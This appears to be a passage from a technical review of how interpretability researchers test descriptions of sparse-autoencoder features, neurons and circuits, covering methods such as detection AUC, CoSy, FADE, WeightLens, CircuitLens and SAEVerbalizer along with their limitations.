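Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested explanations with both random and harder inactive texts, so their results show how much this choice matters for real features. They randomly chose 100 SAE features in each of eight language models. One language model described each feature from its strongest examples and from examples across the rest of its activation range. Another used the description to judge up to 50 new activating texts and 50 random inactive ones. In the harder test, the inactive texts activated another feature with a similar decoder vector.

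They scored the judge by its AUC, here the probability that it is more confident about a random activating text than about a random inactive one. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | AUC, random texts | AUC, harder texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

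The score fell in all eight models, and did so again when the two language models swapped roles. The ranking also changed. With random texts, the descriptions for Gemma-2-9B look clearly better than those for the much older GPT-2, but with harder texts the two score about the same. Comparing them only on random texts would probably have led to the wrong conclusion.

Even the harder texts may be too easy, because features with similar decoder vectors write similar things into the model but may fire on different text. For example, a feature for kittens and a feature for babies might both promote "cute", but it is easy to tell that a text about babies doesn't match a description about kittens.

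### Test pictures made from the description

For image networks, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) developed a method called *CoSy*, which tests a description as follows:

1. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description.
2. The researchers run the network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. They compare the neuron's activations on the two sets, using the AUC and a standardised difference.

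The standardised difference is

(average on generated pictures − average on control photographs) ÷ standard deviation on control photographs

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels they knew. Across four networks, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had one between 0.44 and 0.49. The neurons responded slightly more strongly to the generated pictures than to real photographs of the same things, but the two ranges of responses overlapped a great deal.

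CoSy then compared ways of describing neurons in hidden layers. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, labels from INVERT had an average AUC of 0.96, labels from CLIP-Dissect 0.95, and labels from MILAN 0.44. MILAN often produced vague phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw, so part of its low score may reflect the test rather than the labels. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses labels by their AUC. CoSy and INVERT also share three authors.

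Unlike detection on more text from the same corpus, CoSy tests a description on data from a new source, the generated pictures. A high score is therefore some evidence on the second of the five what-if questions. But the control photographs are a general mixture, so the AUC hardly penalises a description that is too narrow, a weakness it also has in INVERT.

### Do the best descriptions predict effects?

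Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions on both activations and effects. To give the descriptions a good chance, they sampled 300 neurons from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were about 0.6% of the 300,000 that Bills and colleagues had described.

To test whether the descriptions matched the neurons' activations, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description, then placed these in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions (the precision), and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (the recall). For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. Among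 these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores were not associated with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This seems to understate the recall, because GPT-4 had based its descriptions on the strongest activations and the neuron may have responded to Philadelphia only slightly. But it inflates the precision, because even a tiny response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success, so the 64% precision is more worrying than the recall.

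To test a neuron's effects, researchers swapped its activations between two runs of the model. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 when we run the second prompt but give the neuron its activation from the first. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year, at least not by itself.

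They ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places, varying the number of neurons and choosing them in three ways. Choosing the neurons that GPT-4 had most confidently linked to the concept worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked modestly better. It worked much better to choose neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words in the test prompts and low on the other words. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for about 80% of the effect.

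This suggests that the activations contained useful information about effects, but that GPT-4 lost much of it when it turned the activations into a description. The comparison was not quite even, since the successful method could use the activations on the test prompts themselves. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the problem is probably that neurons are the wrong units. Their result does not show that descriptions of SAE features would do equally badly.

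### Features that fire on "cat" and promote "cute"

Some features make little sense until someone looks at their effects. EleutherAI describes one that fired on various function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern. It promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar tokens. "Promotes feminine pronouns" would be a good description, but it would fail a detection test because the judge would look for text containing pronouns.

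In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed describing features by their outputs as well as their inputs. One of their methods, Token Change, amplifies a feature and describes it using the resulting changes in the model's next-token predictions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Input to Output* that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found descriptions based on both inputs and outputs to be more faithful.

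Liu and colleagues think a single description is still not enough. Suppose a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten", and amplifying it promotes "cute" and "lovely". The description "cats" would cover only the input, and "affection" only the output. They therefore built an agent, a language model that can choose and run its own experiments, to write separate descriptions of the input, the output and the link between them.

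The agent tests the input description on new texts that should activate the feature, and on texts just outside the description that should not. To pass, it must get at least 80% of each kind right. For the output description, a language model decides which of the affected tokens fit. The score is

(increases that fit the description − decreases that wrongly fit it) ÷ all increases

If the feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1, the explanation "affectionate words" scores (3 + 2)/6, or about 0.83. The broader explanation "words for an animal's character" scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, because it also covers "fierce". An explanation passes if it scores at least 0.5. A language model also rates the link between input and output from 1 to 5. On a sample of 40 features, its ratings agreed closely with those of two researchers.

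Across 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, the agent's output descriptions scored 66.7% on average, against 27.8% for Token Change. But the comparison strongly favored the agent, which could revise its descriptions up to ten times after seeing these same scores and used about 150 times as many tokens per feature.

In a larger sample, 215 features had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues judged the two meanings to be the same for only 29.3%. For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. For example, one feature fired on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For the remaining 7.0%, the meanings had no clear connection. One of these features fired on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

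These percentages depend on how finely one divides meanings. The label "travel" would cover both tourism and Malibu, and many people would call that a match. Some difference is also inevitable, because a language model predicts what comes next, and the word after "cat" is usually not "cat". But someone who knew only that a feature fires on tourism would not have predicted that it promotes particular islands, so the distinction is useful for anyone who plans to edit the feature.

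### Showing an edit as a picture

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found a way to see the effect of editing a feature in an image network. The network turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The researchers raised or lowered one SAE feature in these vectors, and a second network turned the edited vectors back into an image. The images that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. When the researchers raised the feature, the tail became whiter.

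They then measured whether such pictures help anyone predict a feature's activation. They gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra some evidence about a feature and two new photographs, similar overall but with very different activations. It had to pick the one with the higher activation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one of the two image networks they tested, the percentages of correct answers were:

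| Evidence | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited images | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

GPT-5.6-Terra did better with the top images than with the descriptions, even though it had written the descriptions itself after looking at those images. As with the GPT-2 XL neurons, the descriptions left out some of the information in the examples.

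Gu and colleagues emphasise the value of the edited images, which improved the results in seven of eight settings when added to the top and bottom images. But the bottom images, which activate the feature weakly, helped much more. For birds, adding the bottom images to the top images raised the score by 6.7 points, while adding the edited images raised it by only 1.9. On ImageNet, the edited images made the answers slightly worse. A researcher with limited time would probably do better to collect contrasting photographs first.

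The edits should mainly help predict effects, but this benchmark tests activations, not effects, so their small benefit here is unsurprising. They were also unreliable. When the researchers tried to raise or lower a patch feature, it moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, so some edited images may show something other than the feature.

### When a large effect means little

Delisle and Tan show that deleting a feature and measuring the damage can give badly wrong results about whether the feature matters. Many language models have massive activations, a few values far larger than all the others. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, these caused 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations to lie along a single direction.

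An SAE can rebuild a direction from several features that partly cancel. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation vector is (80, 0). Two features with decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at a strength of 50, add up to exactly (80, 0). If we delete the first feature, (40, −30) remains. The second coordinate is now −30 instead of 0, and the model's predictions may become much worse, although neither feature represented anything about that coordinate.

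Which features an SAE uses for this seems largely accidental. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They also tested four models by deleting only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, as expected if the damage came from the broken cancellation.

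Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards fixed the problem. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the 50 most important features then had a match in another SAE. Descriptions also became more accurate. For the 100 most important features in GPT-2, the AUC rose from 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.727, though the improvement was much smaller when the two language models swapped roles. Without this correction, a researcher who starts with the most important features may end up explaining features that arose by chance during training.

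### Testing a claimed part

Suppose a researcher explains a feature as a combination of "blue" and "square". She can test this explanation by removing a part when it is present, inserting it when it is absent, or varying both parts independently. She needs more than one of these tests, because different computations can give the same result in a single test.

Unit A from the earlier example computes ReLU(b + s − 1), so it needs both parts to activate. Unit B uses neither, because it copies a separate detector for blue squares. We can add a unit D, which computes the smaller of 1 and b + s, so either part is enough to activate it.

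| Experiment | Unit A | Unit B | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "blue" from a blue square | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Insert "blue" into a red circle | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Insert "blue" into a red square | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

If she only removes "blue", she might wrongly conclude that D doesn't use it, because "square" is enough to keep D active. If she only adds "blue" when the picture shows a red circle, she might make the same mistake about A, because A also needs "square". She changes the features b and s inside the network rather than the picture, because painting the circle blue would also change everything else that responds to colour.

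Varying both parts shows how they combine, through the same kind of interaction that Claflin measured. If f(b, s) is the unit's activation, the interaction is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

For A this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for D it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For B it is 0, because changing b and s makes no difference. It would also be 0 for a unit that computed b + s, but changing either part alone would change that unit's activation. Deng and colleagues came close to this design by swapping the country, the relation and then both, but they measured the model's answer instead of a feature's activation.

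Gu and colleagues used insertion to test parts of image features. Their network summarises the whole image in one vector, and they wanted to know which patch features support a target feature of that vector. They scored each patch feature by multiplying its activation by the target's sensitivity to it, then adjusted the highest-scoring ones at the same time. The target moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases.

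When the researchers pushed only a few patch features, the target feature changed little compared with other features of the summary. Their method needed about 32 patch features to be consistently more selective than pushing the patches in the direction that raised the target fastest. An explanation that listed only the top three or four would therefore have left out much of what controls the target. But because the researchers pushed all the patch features at once, the result does not show which were necessary or whether any two interact.

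A high activation score can't replace these experiments. Units A and B have the same activations on all four pictures in the original example, so any description gets the same score for both, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### What does a high score show?

A high detection score is good evidence that a description separates activating texts from the other texts in the test. Researchers often hope that a high score also identifies features that are useful for tasks such as steering a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's interpretability score was the share of texts that a judge classified correctly from the descriptions. To measure steering, they amplified features while the model answered instructions, and another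 judge rated whether the answers expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.298. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the SAE with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with many active features.

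Wang and colleagues then kept only features that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions. This at least roughly doubled the average steering score in each of the three models. The correlation with interpretability fell to −0.069, and they conclude that interpretability does not help, and may even hurt, among the most effective features. But this correlation uses a different measure from the first, each SAE's percentage improvement after selection rather than its final steering score. An SAE that was already good at steering has less room to improve, so the more interpretable SAEs could still be better overall despite a correlation near zero.

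The study also compares whole SAEs rather than individual features, so it does not show whether a well-described feature steers better than a poorly described one in the same dictionary. Choosing an SAE by its detection score is still somewhat better than choosing at random, but it is a poor substitute for testing the SAE on the intended task.

A high score does not even show that the network has learned anything. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. This is consistent with the BERT study's findings for random directions.

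The scores could still be correct for a random network. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without making them all the same. An SAE may therefore find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict its activations on new text. The description is true, but the feature comes from the text, not from anything the network learned.

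Another reply is that an average score hides differences between features. Most features in a random network could respond to single words, while a trained network also has features for ideas that people can express in many ways, such as a legal obligation. If so, researchers should compare the two networks on features that no single word can explain. A test's results are much more informative when it separates trained from untrained networks, as La Rosa and colleagues' formulas did for the highest activations.

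## Direct comparisons of example-based and circuit-based descriptions

Most tests of feature descriptions compare different ways of using activating examples. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions from a model's weights and circuits, then compared their scores with those of example-based descriptions of the same features. They used transcoder features, whose activations they could split into contributions from earlier features.

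### Four scores for one description

The scores come from FADE (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which tests descriptions on four measures because a description can be right in one respect and wrong in another. The measures mostly run from 0 to 1.

Clarity measures whether a description is precise enough for someone to write text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random texts. They calculate the AUC, the probability that a written text activates the feature more than a random one does, and rescale it so that chance gives 0:

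clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

An AUC of 0.95 gives a clarity of 0.9. One feature fired on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". A model given this description will probably generate text about clothing, so the clarity was low.

Responsiveness uses existing texts instead. A language model judge rates each text as expressing the described concept clearly, partly or not at all. The researchers discard the "partly" group and compare the other two with the same formula. The "belt" description did well on this measure, presumably because the texts that activated the feature contained the word.

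Purity, calculated from the same ratings, measures whether the feature also responds to other things. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. Suppose the judge rates 1,000 texts, of which 10 contain "each". Ten texts without it activate the feature more strongly than these, and the other 980 activate it less. A text with "each" then beats 980 of the 990 texts without it and loses to 10, so the responsiveness is 0.98. To calculate purity, the researchers go down the list from the highest activation, note the share of matching texts so far at each match, and average these shares. The matches are in 11th to 20th place, so the shares rise from 1/11 to 10/20 and the purity is only 0.33.

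Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the described concept. The researchers let the model continue random texts with the feature set to zero and to several other strengths, then use the most effective strength. For a "cats" feature, if 5% of the continuations mention cats at zero and 24% do at the most effective strength, faithfulness is (0.24 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.2. The measure can miss features that suppress a concept, and it doesn't check whether the continuations still make sense.

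### Reading a description from the weights

One of the two methods in *Circuit Insights*, WeightLens, needs no collection of texts. It starts with the earliest layer and describes each feature as follows:

1. It compares the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token. Any token whose dot product stands out from the rest by at least 4 standard deviations (4.5 in some models) becomes a candidate.
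2. It compares the encoder vector with the decoder vectors of all features in earlier layers. If an earlier feature has an unusually strong connection, the tokens in its description also become candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

The program then merges different forms of the same word. It can also add the tokens that the feature promotes in the output.

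A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that activates on "all" shows why WeightLens needs all three steps. The token embeddings most strongly connected to it were those of "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these tokens activated it. It also had a very strong connection from a layer-18 feature whose top tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens can therefore find "all" in step 2 and discard the irrelevant tokens in step 3.

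At least one token passed the check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features fire on a word only in a particular context, so they stay inactive when the input is that word alone.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 features per layer and compared WeightLens with two example-based methods. One set of descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features. The other came from MaxAct*, a method from the FADE study that shows a language model 15 texts drawn from the 1,000 that most activate a feature. The averages over the ten layers they report for Gemma-2-2B are:

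| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens did distinctly better on clarity and slightly better on responsiveness, but worse on purity. A layer-3 feature illustrates the low purity. Neuronpedia describes it as firing on Python code that draws graphs. WeightLens found the token "receptor", which does activate the feature and appears in many of its top examples. It also found "plots" and "plotted" through an earlier feature, but discarded them because neither token activated the layer-3 feature on its own. The final description was correct about "receptor" but omitted graph drawing.

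WeightLens's advantage in clarity may come less from the weights than from its third step, which keeps only tokens that activate the feature. Clarity measures whether text written from a description activates the feature, so WeightLens descriptions have already been partly tested for it, while the example-based descriptions have not. A fairer comparison would take the most common words from the activating examples, run each one alone, and keep only those that activate the feature.

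The method also can't describe a feature if no token passes the check. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that Neuronpedia's example-based descriptions of these features were poor too. A feature that responds to context is evidently hard to describe from either its weights or its top examples.

### Keeping only the words that contributed

CircuitLens, the other method, is meant for such features. It starts with activating examples but uses circuits to decide which parts of them to show:

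1. It samples 100 texts from across the feature's activation range, with extra weight on the rare high activations.
2. In each text, it calculates how much every earlier token contributed to the feature through each attention head. It keeps the activating token and the largest contributors, and replaces the other words with gaps.
3. It lets the model continue the text and marks the new tokens to which the feature contributed.
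4. It groups texts in which similar earlier features and attention heads activated the feature.
5. A language model describes each group, then merges the descriptions into one.

In the fourth step, CircuitLens measures how similar two texts are by the IoU of their sets of contributors.

The second step helped explain feature L12F619 (number 619 in layer 12), whose activating words had no clear general pattern. After CircuitLens removed the words that contributed little, the researchers could see that the feature fires on things that were mentioned earlier in the text or that follow words such as "the", "this" or "former". For example, we would expect it to fire on the second "dog" in "A dog barked at us, and then the dog ran off". Someone who saw only that word highlighted might guess that the feature was about animals.

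The feature L21F91 fires on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helps the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". For example, after a sentence about a newly proposed mechanism, the feature helped the model write that the mechanism "is based on" something. Both cases are persuasive, but the researchers chose them as illustrations. They also calculated the contributions with the attention scores fixed, and do not report deleting either feature to confirm its role.

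Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *ADAG* that the activating word is often not enough to explain an activation. They calculated how much each earlier token contributed to the highest activations of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. Cutting examples down to short snippets may therefore remove some of the words that made a feature fire.

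The groups in the fourth step can help explain polysemantic features. On average, CircuitLens found 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These numbers depend on how similar two texts must be to share a group, so they are not counts of a feature's meanings. For one feature that fires on colours, a strict setting produced one group for white clothes and another for green or black containers, and left out a grey mouse. A looser setting put all of these texts into one group, which was easier to interpret, and the texts did share many earlier features for colours and materials.

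### More text or better circuits?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran CircuitLens on 24 million tokens of text and again on the 2.3 billion tokens that they used for MaxAct*. These are the averages over the same ten layers of Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Tokens | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens and WeightLens | 24 million | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
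| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

MaxAct* scores lower here than in the WeightLens comparison, so the two tables apparently cover different features, and we shouldn't compare their rows directly.

CircuitLens did much better than MaxAct* on clarity, somewhat better on responsiveness and about equally well on purity when both used the same 2.3 billion tokens. This is the best evidence that information about circuits improves descriptions. But CircuitLens also had the language model describe groups of texts separately, with instructions designed for its shortened examples. Testing the same instructions with random groups and random gaps in the examples would help show how much the circuit information contributes.

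The researchers call the results on 24 million tokens competitive, which seems generous. On average, CircuitLens matched MaxAct* in clarity but was far behind in responsiveness and purity. Adding the WeightLens tokens narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers also varied dataset size and sampling method together, sampling the smaller dataset across the whole activation range and the larger one from the top. They argue that sampling the whole range gives a more faithful picture of a feature, but we can't tell from these runs whether it raised or lowered the scores.

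### Did the scores test the circuits?

Both methods use the model's internal connections, yet three of the four measures are only about when a feature fires. For the feature that fires on "all", WeightLens found a strong connection from a particular layer-18 feature, but the description it returned was just "all". A layer-20 feature that detected the word without the layer-18 feature could get the same description and the same score. Units A and B would likewise both be described as "blue square". None of the measures uses the circuit to predict what happens when someone deletes an earlier feature, though that is the prediction a circuit should be most useful for.

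Measuring faithfulness does involve an intervention, but all the methods scored so low that the scores hardly distinguish them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that changing a single transcoder feature has little effect because the model can reach the same result in other ways, and they propose changing groups of features instead. Their explanation is plausible given the FADE study, in which example-based descriptions of SAE features in a similar layer of the same model scored about 0.17, while descriptions of its MLP neurons scored about 0.01. Transcoder features contribute to the residual stream much as MLP neurons do, whereas those SAE features represent the whole stream.

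The judge is also a language model, and its mistakes may affect some descriptions more than others. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, their usual judge, with the larger GPT-4o. The two models' ratings matched on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to a concept, but on only 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing the concept. Checking a text for the word "all" is easier than deciding whether it refers to something already mentioned, so a judge may score WeightLens's lists of words higher than a correct description of a more abstract pattern. Five of FADE's seven authors also co-wrote *Circuit Insights*, so a comparison on another group's tests would be useful.

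### Reading a description from the vector

Researchers have also tried to describe a feature from its decoder vector alone. A simple method lists the tokens whose probability the vector raises most. The FADE study compared such lists with MaxAct* on SAE features in Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Promoted tokens | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
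| Faithfulness | 0.29 | 0.21 |

As expected, the lists predicted effects better, and MaxAct* predicted activations better. This difference is a reason not to combine the four scores into an overall ranking.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn a decoder vector into a sentence. They add the vector to the model's internal activations while it processes a fixed request for an explanation. If h is the activation vector at one of the tokens in the request, the model continues with

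h + α × n × v

where v is the decoder vector scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activation vectors at the chosen tokens, and α is usually 0.2. If n is 50, for instance, the researchers add a vector of length 10. They keep the layers before this point fixed and train the later ones to produce the explanation.

The model does not take a feature's activating examples as input, and Meng and colleagues argue that its explanations are therefore less superficial than summaries of those examples. But its training still ties it to examples. The researchers trained their main version on 48,000 features with explanations from Neuronpedia. A language model had inferred these explanations from top-activating texts, and another had kept only those that the examples supported well. The trained model has therefore learned which vectors usually go with which example-based descriptions. If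 these descriptions are often too broad, it will learn to write broad descriptions too.

The test has the same limitation. A judge decided whether each new explanation agreed with the one from Neuronpedia. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the two agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 features outside the training set, and for 56.1% of features whose reference explanations had passed a stricter filter. Before training, agreement was below 3% on every test set. The result is impressive for a model that sees only a vector. But all the test features had passed a filter for explanations that fit their examples, so agreement would probably be lower on features chosen at random. A correct new explanation also counts as a failure if Neuronpedia's is wrong, much as a guess from a circuit counted as a failure in the blind case studies when it differed from the examples.

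Meng and colleagues show some cases where the new explanation seems better. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model answered "forever". The feature's highest activations were always on the word "forever", so the shorter answer appears more accurate. But the researchers had to look at the activating examples to establish this.

Adding the decoder vectors of a feature for river names and a feature for overflowing gave "river overflow", and doing the same with features for enthusiasm and coffee gave "love of coffee". The model can evidently combine the meanings of two directions into a sensible phrase. However, these selected examples do not show that a network that represents an overflowing river computes that representation from those two features.

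A more basic problem is that SAEVerbalizer, like a meta-SAE, uses only a feature's decoder vector, which doesn't determine when the feature fires. It can't distinguish two features that have the same decoder vector but fire on quite different texts. It can predict activations only because a feature's inputs and effects are usually related, so it may do worst on features where they aren't, such as the one that fires on "progress" and promotes British spellings.

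### What people understand from each kind

No published study appears to compare what people understand about the same feature when given activating examples, a formula or a circuit. The questions in such a study would have to cover the effects of deleting parts of the network as well as responses to new inputs. Otherwise, people given the circuit would have little chance to use the extra information it contains.

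The closest experiment compares two forms of example-based description. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 SAE features from GPT-2 Small, written in ordinary English or in the researchers' structured notation. The participants did not see the activating examples. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and a near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

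Participants did at least as well on average with the structured descriptions for 9 of the 12 features. One feature fired on forms of "expected to". Its structured description gave only the words, but its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. This led a participant to write, as a near miss, a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to", which strongly activated the feature. For another feature, the structured description had too little detail. Participants who read that the feature responds to days of the week often wrote just "Monday", which activated it only slightly, while the English description led them to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

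Asking for a near miss is a good test of whether people know where a feature stops firing, which random texts often can't show. The study was small, though, all the participants came from the researchers' own institution, and the researchers chose features for which both descriptions were accurate. The result suggests that the form of a description affects what people learn from it. But a language model wrote both kinds of description from activating examples, so the study doesn't show whether a description of a feature's parts would have taught people more.

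*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured how well descriptions predict a neuron's activations over a whole collection of images rather than just its strongest activations. Online raters mainly judged whether a described concept was present in an image, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these answers and the activations. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a single rater will correctly mark about 9 of them but also wrongly mark about 129 of the others. The researchers therefore combined several ratings per image and concentrated on the most informative images.

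Weighted sums of concepts did best overall, ahead of descriptions by language models. Two of the researchers had developed the weighted-sum method, which was designed to predict the whole activation range, so the measure suits it well. The comparison is still useful for choosing a description that predicts activations. It doesn't measure what people understand from a weighted sum, because the raters only had to recognise concepts, not predict what a neuron would do.

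The evidence from people is more limited for circuits. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), six people checked the meanings that researchers had given to intermediate parts of circuits in image networks. Arora and colleagues compared human labels with automatic ones for eight groups of features in the circuit that Llama 3.1 8B uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A language model used each label to predict which input tokens contributed to the group and which outputs the group supported. The average correlation for inputs was 0.78 using human labels and 0.77 using automatic ones, and for outputs it was 0.65 and 0.81. The automatic method had an advantage because it wrote separate descriptions of the inputs and outputs and kept the candidates that scored best on this same test.

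Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group a circuit's features based on their existing descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas, its groups included one for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. By automated scoring, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. But if the descriptions of the individual features came from activating examples, much of the language model's information about the circuit did too.
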